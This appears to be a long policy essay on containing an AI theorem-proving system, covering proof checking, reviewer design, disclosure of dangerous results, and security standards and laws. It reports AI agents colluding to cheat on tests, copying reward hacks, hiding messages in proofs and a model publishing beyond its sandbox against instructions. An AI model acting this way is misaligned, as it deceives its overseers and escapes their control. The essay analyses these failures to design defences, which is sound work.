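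An error that gets past review can spread to later work. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written manuscripts in October, a day after it published them. One contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts verified in Lean. This is another reason for a contained system to keep only lemmas that the proof checker has accepted, even if reviewers approved of others.

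### Hidden messages between reviewers

Negozio's protocol lets the systems read one another's proofs, and each proof has room for a hidden message. Negozio dismisses messages that nobody reports, on the grounds that "undetected means unreceived". But if two systems share a code, the intended reader can understand a message that looks like ordinary text to everyone else. It then has to choose between a reward for reporting the message and whatever the sender has offered. If it keeps quiet, the message gets through without anyone else detecting it.

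A dishonest majority could also abuse reports of hidden messages. Since the consistent group decides whether a message exists, the majority could falsely confirm one in an honest system's proof and have that system terminated.

The penalties may also deter less than they seem to. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how the research organisation METR investigated the July breach at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on their tests. Some described themselves as "sacrificing" their own success for the swarm. Loss of reputation and termination work best as penalties on a system that cares about its own fate, and those agents apparently put the group first. The investigators relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

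It is also unclear whether agents would report each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence that any agent in the swarm tried to report or stop the cheating. This may be partly because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How cheating spreads through a shared record

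Models can also influence each other without hidden messages, by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to explain the problem if they could not complete the task. This is much like giving a prover a faulty specification, which it can either exploit or report.

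Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Rejection kept the cheats from counting as successes but left them as examples for other agents to copy. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work would stop this, but operators of a proof system lose little by hiding such work from the other models.

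Two other experiments suggest rules for a proof system. In the first, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. It therefore seems wise to start a fresh copy of the model for each proof. In the second, an honest agent pointed out the faulty test to its teammates. Afterwards, 20% of them still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Review should therefore finish before the system tells any model that a proof has succeeded.

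Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them involved programming. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Operators can't assume that another model will behave as well, but they can run similar experiments before choosing their reviewers.

Negozio's rule that systems must not see each other's verdicts fits these results well, but the paper's own pseudocode breaks it by giving every system the full list of submissions, including the verdicts. This is easy to fix, but it is also an easy mistake to make in a real system.

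### What to leave to isolated reviewers

AI reviewers are most useful when they look for faults that something more reliable can confirm. For example, any two different large primes satisfied the faulty statement of the twin prime conjecture. A reviewer could object that the statement allows 101 and 1,009, and prove in Lean that it does. The proof checker can confirm that proof whether or not the reviewer is honest.

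This also avoids some of the problems with voting. In the test on Colombian law, nearly every question had at least one model that knew the answer, but the majority often outvoted it. If a single reviewer can stop a proof by supplying evidence that a checker accepts, the others can't outvote it. Reviewers that always object are only a nuisance, because software can set aside unsupported objections for a person to look at later. A group of dishonest reviewers gains little by approving everything, because no number of approvals opens the release gate.

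| Question | Who should settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal proof establish the specification? | The proof checker |
| Is an informal argument worth formalising? | AI reviewers, since a mistake costs only time |
| Does the specification say what people meant? | People, after AI reviewers have searched for faults |
| Does the English summary match the theorem? | People, after AI reviewers have flagged discrepancies |
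| May a result leave, or may the limits change? | People, under rules they set in advance |

Operators can score reviewers on examples with known answers instead of on how often they agree, much as Hossain and colleagues recommend. Such examples are easy to make in formal mathematics. An engineer can take a theorem from Mathlib, delete one condition, and ask the reviewer whether the statement still matches its English description. If half the examples are intact, a reviewer that always objects scores 50%. But the scores can catch careless reviewers more reliably than hostile ones, because a hostile model may recognise a well-known theorem as a test, review it correctly, and give a false review only when the theorem is new.

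The links between models can be very limited. Each reviewer can run on its own machine and receive only the proof, the specification and the definitions. Software can hold all the verdicts until every reviewer has finished. A reviewer that rejects a proof needs to send only the number of the faulty step and one of, say, eight kinds of error, which takes about 13 bits for a proof of 1,000 steps. Without the explanation a human colleague would give, the writing model may need several more attempts to repair the proof, but that is probably acceptable for a system that can work on a problem for days.

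## When should a proof stay unpublished, and how can outsiders then check it?

A proof checker and good reviewers can establish that a result is correct, but someone must still decide whether to publish it. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a research model that made this decision itself. OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to post its results only to the workplace chat service Slack. Under the contest's rules, entrants submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed those rules, although its sandbox was supposed to block outside access.

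OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, and the last of them needed only 2,890 steps. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The idea was a harmless improvement to a training method, but a fast way to factor large numbers would have spread just as easily, and nobody could have recalled it once others had read it.

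Telling the model to use Slack did not keep the result internal. The model had two conflicting sets of rules, and OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI has since trained them to remember better and added monitoring that can pause a session. But a ban on publishing is much safer if the model has no way to publish. Network isolation should block every way out except the release gate, and only people should hold the passwords for publishing.

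### The case for publishing

Operators should probably publish most proofs, because outsiders find faults that the checker and the operators miss. The largest test of this was on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

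OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the next day and also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit, while Infobae cites a Scientific American article that credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have avoided the withdrawals by publishing a day later.

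OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations is a clearer example of what outsiders can catch when a proof is published. On September 8 the company published a proof in ordinary language together with a Lean version. Four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the ordinary-language proof. Outsiders could not have noticed the mismatch if OpenAI had released only one version.

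Openness helps less when there is too much to read. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who posed the four questions about Lean proofs, went through 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field. He found only seven relevant and one formally verified, Infobae reports. Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. A contained system could avoid this problem by releasing a few proofs at a time, which its release schedule might require anyway.

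An advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that OpenAI release results promptly and state the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Operators of a contained system could safely publish the name and the prompts, since people write both. Computing times are riskier because a model can influence how long it works, so they should publish only a rounded total.

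### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI was more cautious with its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Its model wrote the proof on September 9, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on October 16, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 but gave the proof only to a committee of five physicists.

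The committee accepted the proof on November 10. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, it then published about a million lines of Lean but still withheld the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which its members did not claim to understand fully. On November 25 it released everything else it had.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains why the committee considered the check worthwhile. Software had verified the formal proof, but the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

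Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy had prevented anyone from challenging OpenAI's claims. A commenter compared the arrangement to a preprint server that posts extraordinary titles and abstracts but withholds the papers.

This is a good objection to announcing a result before anyone can see the evidence, but a much weaker objection to checking the result first. If OpenAI had stayed silent until the committee finished, nobody would have had to accept or dispute a proof they couldn't read. The committee favours a short, fixed hold, followed by release together with an assessment. It also thinks different people should set and apply such a policy.

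### Results that can do harm

None of these proofs was dangerous to know, but a proof that weakens encryption can be.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a mild case. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that the US standards agency NIST was considering because it should resist quantum computers. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

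Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, shared advance copies of its research with the US government and industry, and published on July 28. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process. Deciding to publish was fairly easy because nobody was relying on HAWK yet. Anthropic leaves it to academia, government and industry to decide what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people already use.

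### How long can a result stay secret?

Secrecy protects people only until somebody else finds the same result, which may not take long. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers relied on, said that any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above 0. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

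Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both found their methods on October 16. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that its model had no human input and calls OpenAI's result independent and concurrent. OpenAI published on October 26, and Anthropic followed within hours. If either company had kept its result secret, the other would still have had its own. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the result does not directly break existing encryption, so neither company had to seriously consider secrecy.

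Discovery on the same day was partly luck, but near-ties will probably be common because the leading companies try models of similar ability on the same famous problems. A rumour can also prompt a company to start work on a problem. OpenAI began work on Navier–Stokes on September 1, after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and announced a proof a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

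A simple model gives a sense of how long a secret might last. Suppose that n other groups are working on a problem independently, and that each would need a years on average to solve it, with the same chance of success in any given week. Then

```
chance that nobody else has solved it after t years = e^(−n·t/a)
```

The table assumes four groups that would each need two years on average. In the last column, news that a solution exists halves that time.

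| Time that defenders need | Chance the secret lasts, if nobody knows a solution exists | Chance the secret lasts, if people know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 72% |
| 1 year | 14% | 2% |
| 3 years | 0.2% | 0.0006% |

The inputs are guesses, but for any plausible values the chance that secrecy lasts falls steeply with time. Secrecy can protect a program while its developers write a repair, but it is unlikely to last through a change of encryption standards, which takes years. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a second discoverer may be another careful laboratory rather than an attacker, and the two could agree to wait before publishing.

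### Earlier attempts to restrict publication

Governments and scientists have tried to hold back research many times. Three of these attempts differ in who made the decision and how binding it was.

| Restriction | Who decided | Test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of cryptography papers in the US, proposed in 1981 | The authors, after advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) | Would publication harm national security? | Some authors took part, and open research kept growing |
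| Invention secrecy orders in the US, under a 1951 law | The patent office, on the advice of defence agencies | Would disclosure be detrimental to national security? | About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s |
| Two papers on H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | The journals, after advice from a US government board | Do the benefits of full publication outweigh the risk of misuse? | The board changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full |

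University researchers began publishing important work on cryptography in the 1970s. The NSA worried that foreign governments would learn from it, and its director, Bobby Ray Inman, asked for a way to see papers before publication. The American Council on Education convened a study group, which proposed a voluntary system that let authors ignore the agency's advice. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had imposed a secrecy order on his cipher device in 1978 and lifted it within months, after he protested publicly.

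Even when an author agreed not to publish a paper, it could still become public. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Stricter secrecy did not prevent rediscovery either. In 1973 a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out a version of RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977, and GCHQ's work remained secret until 1997. Secrecy gave Britain a lead of about four years over the public, when very few people worked on such problems and none had AI.

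Invention secrecy orders have more force, since an inventor who violates one can go to prison. But they apply to inventions in patent applications, and nobody can patent a pure theorem. An order could therefore cover a device that uses a new attack more easily than it could cover the proof that the attack works.

The flu dispute began after two teams made versions of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the methods and other details that might help someone repeat the work. The plan was to give those details only to scientists who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do so. After seeing revised manuscripts and new information, the board supported full publication in March 2012, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for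 the other. The review had also started only after both teams had finished their experiments and the leader of one had described the findings at a conference.

Scientists have sometimes decided for themselves not to publish a result. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson recalls that in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. Very few people knew about the calculation, and a government at war soon took over the work, so the example may not apply to a result that several companies' models could find.

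The operators of a contained system have some advantages over all these people. The result cannot leave until they approve it, so they do not need to persuade an author to wait. They can also judge the subject before the models start work, which the flu board could not do. But a company has commercial reasons to announce a result, so it should not be the only judge.

### Delay, disclosure and committees

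A fixed delay suits a flaw that somebody can repair. The operators tell the people responsible for the repair, agree on a publication date with them, and keep to it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes the usual practice in software security, which is to publish full technical details 30 days after a repair is released. Without a fixed date, people who are embarrassed by a flaw, or unsure how serious it is, can always find a reason to wait longer.

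Private disclosure becomes difficult when a flaw affects nearly everyone. Anthropic could tell HAWK's designers privately, but a flaw in the encryption that protects most websites would affect thousands of organisations, and it would not stay secret if all of them were told. The operators would have to start with standards bodies and a few large software companies, which would give those companies an early advantage.

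When a result has to stay secret for longer, a committee of outside experts can examine it, once the operators or a government have cleared them to see secret material. They could work inside the environment, compare the specification with the claim, and run the proof checker on a computer of their own, then report their verdict in a fixed format. Outsiders would have to trust the committee instead of the operators, so it matters who chooses the members.

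The reviews of October 2026 were weak in this respect. OpenAI chose three computer scientists, two of whom had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to examine its 3-SAT result. The three said that nobody should take their involvement as certification and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. The day before the announcement, an advisory panel had recommended against choosing reviewers in advance because they get unequal access, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Ryan Williams of MIT, one of the three, told AFP it was "worrisome" that companies decide what to publish and when (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). A professional society could choose the reviewers instead, since it has less to gain from the announcement.

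Outsiders can test a practical attack on encryption by creating a new key that protects nothing, keeping the secret half, and sending the public half to the operators. If the operators return the secret half, they almost certainly have a working attack, and outsiders learn nothing about how it works. Anthropic used the same kind of test internally to gain confidence in an attack on a weakened cipher. The test works only if the attack is fast enough to carry out. By contrast, checking a theoretical attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, took two Anthropic researchers nearly a month.

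### Proving that a proof exists

If outsiders cannot test the result or the operators' honesty, a zero-knowledge proof may help. It convinces a verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. In a classic example from the 1980s, a prover claims to have coloured each point in a network red, green or blue so that no two points joined by a line have the same colour.

1. The prover swaps the three colours at random, for example by exchanging red and blue everywhere, and covers every point.
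2. The verifier picks one line at random.
3. The prover uncovers the two ends of that line, and the verifier checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must fail. In a network of 100 lines, a cheating prover therefore has at most a 99% chance of passing each round, and about a 1 in 540 million chance of passing 2,000 rounds. An honest prover always passes. The verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, which it could have made up without the prover, so it learns nothing about the colouring. In practice, encryption replaces the covers.

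The same method works for theorems. Whether a theorem has a formal proof of limited length is a question in NP. A program can translate any such question into one about colouring a network, and translate the formal proof into a valid colouring. The network would be enormous, so practical systems encode the proof checker's rules more directly.

*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) is such a system for Lean. It expresses the rules for checking a proof term as a long list of equations and produces a short piece of data showing that the prover knows values that satisfy them all. Anyone can check this data without asking the prover any questions. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, *zkPi* succeeded on 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib. The NSA gave *zkPi* its award for the best cybersecurity paper (SoS-VO, *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity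 Paper Competition Winner*).

These results are impressive for a first system, but it could not check most of Mathlib within the time limit, and a proof of 17 million lines would take far more work to check than a typical Mathlib theorem. Another approach is to run an ordinary Lean checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly on hidden input. This avoids rewriting Lean's rules as equations, but the machine has to prove every step the processor takes, which takes a lot of computation.

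When a design releases only the word "proved", outsiders have to trust the operators' claim that the checker ran. A zero-knowledge proof would let them verify that claim. They could themselves read the specification and its definitions, where the Yang–Mills committee found its main problem. The proof's text would stay inside, along with any message hidden in it.

A trusted program should generate the zero-knowledge proof with its own random numbers. The AI must not generate it, because different random numbers give a huge number of valid zero-knowledge proofs for each theorem, and an AI that picked the numbers could use them to send a message. The program should also round the size of the calculation up to a standard value, since the exact size could reveal how long the hidden proof is.

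The method also inherits any bug in Lean's rules or in the program that encodes them. If someone later finds such a bug, outsiders cannot examine the hidden proof to see whether it exploited the bug. The operators would have to keep a sealed copy of the hidden proof and produce a new zero-knowledge proof with the corrected checker.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

Google tried this kind of disclosure for an attack rather than a theorem. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced on March 31 that a future quantum computer could break a common form of encryption, used by Bitcoin among others, with about one-twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. Google wanted to warn defenders without giving attackers the method. It could not prove its claim by breaking a test key, because no existing quantum computer can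 run the attack, so it published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a design with the stated resource requirements.

The hidden input was a quantum circuit, the list of operations for the most important part of the attack. A public program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the operations. The zero-knowledge proof showed that the program had run correctly and reported operation counts below the stated limits.

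Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a valid proof for a circuit that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. It appeared better only because flaws in Google's program had let it pass with false resource counts. The proof guaranteed only that the flawed program ran as written. Google repaired the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. As Trail of Bits argues, the technique still requires trust, but moves it from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

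The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that needed about 1% more qubits than Google's and about 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he explains that the main technique was already in a paper his team had published a few months earlier on a different problem. Google would have had to withhold that paper too to protect the secret.

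Gidney expects such secrecy to fail even without a clue of this kind. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

That conclusion seems right for Google's circuits, since nobody could use them yet and defenders needed a reliable estimate of the danger. The experiment at least partly succeeded, because defenders got the estimate on the first day. But it is a poor model for an attack that works on today's computers, because the claim "we can factor any 2,048-bit number in an hour" would start a race to find the method, however well the zero-knowledge proof hid it. Zero-knowledge proofs are much better suited to a theorem that is safe to announce but whose proof might carry a hidden message or reveal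 the code of a private program.

If a contained system broke widely used encryption, its operators would probably have to keep even the claim secret at first. They could let a small cleared committee confirm the attack with test keys, then tell the few organisations able to start replacing the encryption. An unexplained rush to replace it would make people suspicious, so the organisations would need a public reason, and the threat from quantum computers already provides one. The operators should still set a date to publish the warning, if not the method, because another company's model might find the same attack in the meantime.

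## What do security standards and laws require?

An organisation that built the example system today would decide for itself how tightly to isolate it, who controls the release gate and whether outsiders may inspect it. Most security standards for AI companies address how to stop people from stealing a model's weights, not how to contain the model. Laws in Europe and California have begun to cover models that a company uses only internally, but they leave the company to design most of the protection.

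### RAND's security levels

The best-known standard is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
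| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These attackers are people trying to reach the weights, whereas a contained AI starts on the machines that hold them. It may also work with many other agents. About 1,200 agents worked together during the July incident at OpenAI. That is more than the number of people in RAND's top category, although RAND assumes those people are years ahead of publicly known techniques.

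Many of RAND's measures therefore do little to contain an AI:

| Measure | Effect on an outside thief | Effect on a model inside |
|---|---|---|
| Give fewer staff access to the weights | Fewer people to bribe or hack | Little |
| Encrypt stored weights | A stolen drive is useless | Little, because the machine must decrypt the weights to run the model |
| Limit the physical bandwidth out of the cluster | Copying the weights takes far longer | The same, but short messages still get out |
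| Isolate the network completely | The thief needs physical access or an insider | No network route out |

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. The SL5 Task Force has since begun to turn the level into designs for data centres. A data centre built to that level would have much of the hardware that a contained proof system needs. But the levels deal with theft, so its operators would still have to decide what an approved message may contain.

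### The US catalogue of controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. It fits containment better than RAND's levels because many of its controls limit what leaves a system, regardless of the sender. The controls below matter most.

| Control | What it requires | Equivalent in the example system |
|---|---|---|
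| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Information moves only as an approved policy allows | The models may send proofs only to the checker |
| AC-4(7), one-way flow | Hardware enforces the direction | A data diode |
| AC-4(25), data sanitisation | Software cleans data that crosses between security domains | The gate renames variables and deletes comments |
| SC-7, boundary protection | The operator monitors and controls traffic at the outer edge and at key internal boundaries | Firewalls around the cluster and between models |
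| SC-7(10), exfiltration | The operator prevents data from being smuggled out, and tests this | Attack tests from inside |
| SC-31, covert channel analysis | The operator looks for covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth | The calculation for the daily release at noon |

AC-4(25) comes closest to a rule about messages hidden in approved outputs, because it lists steganography among the things that sanitisation can aim to reduce. But it sets no limit in bits, so an operator could satisfy it by deleting the comments from a proof and still leave the AI free to choose among thousands of arguments. SC-31 calls for a measurement, but only of covert channels, and a proof is a channel that the operators opened on purpose. An operator who adopted both controls would therefore not have to calculate how much information the AI could send through its choice of proof.

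Federal agencies must use the catalogue, but private AI companies can ignore it unless a contract or another rule requires it. NIST also groups the controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. The high baseline includes AC-4, SC-7 and a rule that blocks network traffic unless somebody has allowed it, but it leaves out one-way hardware, sanitisation, exfiltration tests and covert channel analysis. An agency could therefore meet the high baseline for a contained AI without checking what the timing of its answers reveals.

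### Europe and California

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied in the European Union since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure.

A code of practice published on July 10, 2025, explains what this could mean. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must protect a model throughout its life, including before release. Unlike RAND's levels, the chapter treats the model itself as a possible insider that might copy out its own weights or sabotage the company's work. Signatories must also send a first report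 of any serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's escape with its own weights, within five days.

The Act is less clear about whether it covers a model that never leaves the company. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts models that serve purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company that built a model only to prove theorems in a closed cluster could probably argue either that the Act covers the model or that it doesn't.

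California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 1, 2026, is more explicit. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The companies must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule.

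This is the clearest binding duty on a model that nobody outside the company can use. Its weakness is that the company chooses the safeguards. The act would fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but a framework could comply without promising an air gap, a limit on outbound data or a release gate. The theft of an encryption key might also fall far short of the act's high threshold for "catastrophic", which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

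Both laws put these duties on the model's developer. A mathematics institute that copied another developer's finished model onto its own cluster would generally have none of these duties, even though it would run the release gate.

### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers:

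- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord's first layer amounts to a containment duty, and it covers training as well as release. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. An executive order signed the same day mainly changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence". The order "imposes no obligations on private parties", according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

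The administration's earlier measures did not fill the gap. A June 2 order set up a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but it expressly bars reading any of its provisions as authorizing compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. A presidential memorandum signed three days later directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, it also directs them to guard advanced models and data centres against foreign adversaries, so this measure too is aimed at theft by outsiders.

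The accord gained deadlines on December 3, when the companies met the government's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Under these deadlines, the auditors could start work a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for them to finish.

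### What the companies have promised

Company policies are more specific about isolation than the laws are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm on its own. One way to show that a misaligned model is safe is to demonstrate that it "lacks access to output channels" or cannot persist long enough to do harm. The framework suggests limiting internet access, credentials, files and memory. It also suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past weaker versions of the real barriers. A model that fails this test probably can't get past the real barriers either.

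But isolation is only one of five arguments OpenAI can use. The others are that the model is incapable of acting alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions and that monitoring would catch it. The framework calls for one or more of the five for each way that severe harm could happen, so OpenAI could in principle rely on a model's good values and leave its network connections open. OpenAI also describes the measures as illustrations rather than a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, similarly finds that the sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment."

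The strictest promise applies to models with what OpenAI calls Critical capability, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, so it can end the halt itself. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which OpenAI's board can reverse. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may not last.

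OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the European and Californian rules. Published in May 2026, it covers models released to the public and "in some cases" models in internal use, where the risk is that they get around oversight. Its most relevant sentence is "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", where egress means outbound traffic. Two months after publication, models left OpenAI's sandbox through a package service that had outside access. The words "by default" allow exceptions, but the document does not list them or explain who approves them.

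When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. These limits work whether the thief is a person or a model, but like any cap on volume, they do little to protect short secrets. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

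The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend roughly level 2 for a model that could substantially help with biological weapons and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. For models that might undermine human control, it proposes automatic monitoring of their written reasoning, but notes that this will stop being enough once the models can reason in ways that monitors cannot follow.

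### Where the rules stop

The four reasons to limit a system's output get very uneven treatment.

| Reason | Closest rule or promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may act on outside machines | The accord's controls, and OpenAI's sandboxing | How strong the isolation must be |
| Its output may manipulate readers | Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation | Protection for the people who read a contained system's output |
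| A correct result may be dangerous | Company tests of biological, chemical and hacking ability | Review of each result before release |
| Secrets may leak | RAND's levels, and the European and Californian duties | Keys and other short secrets |

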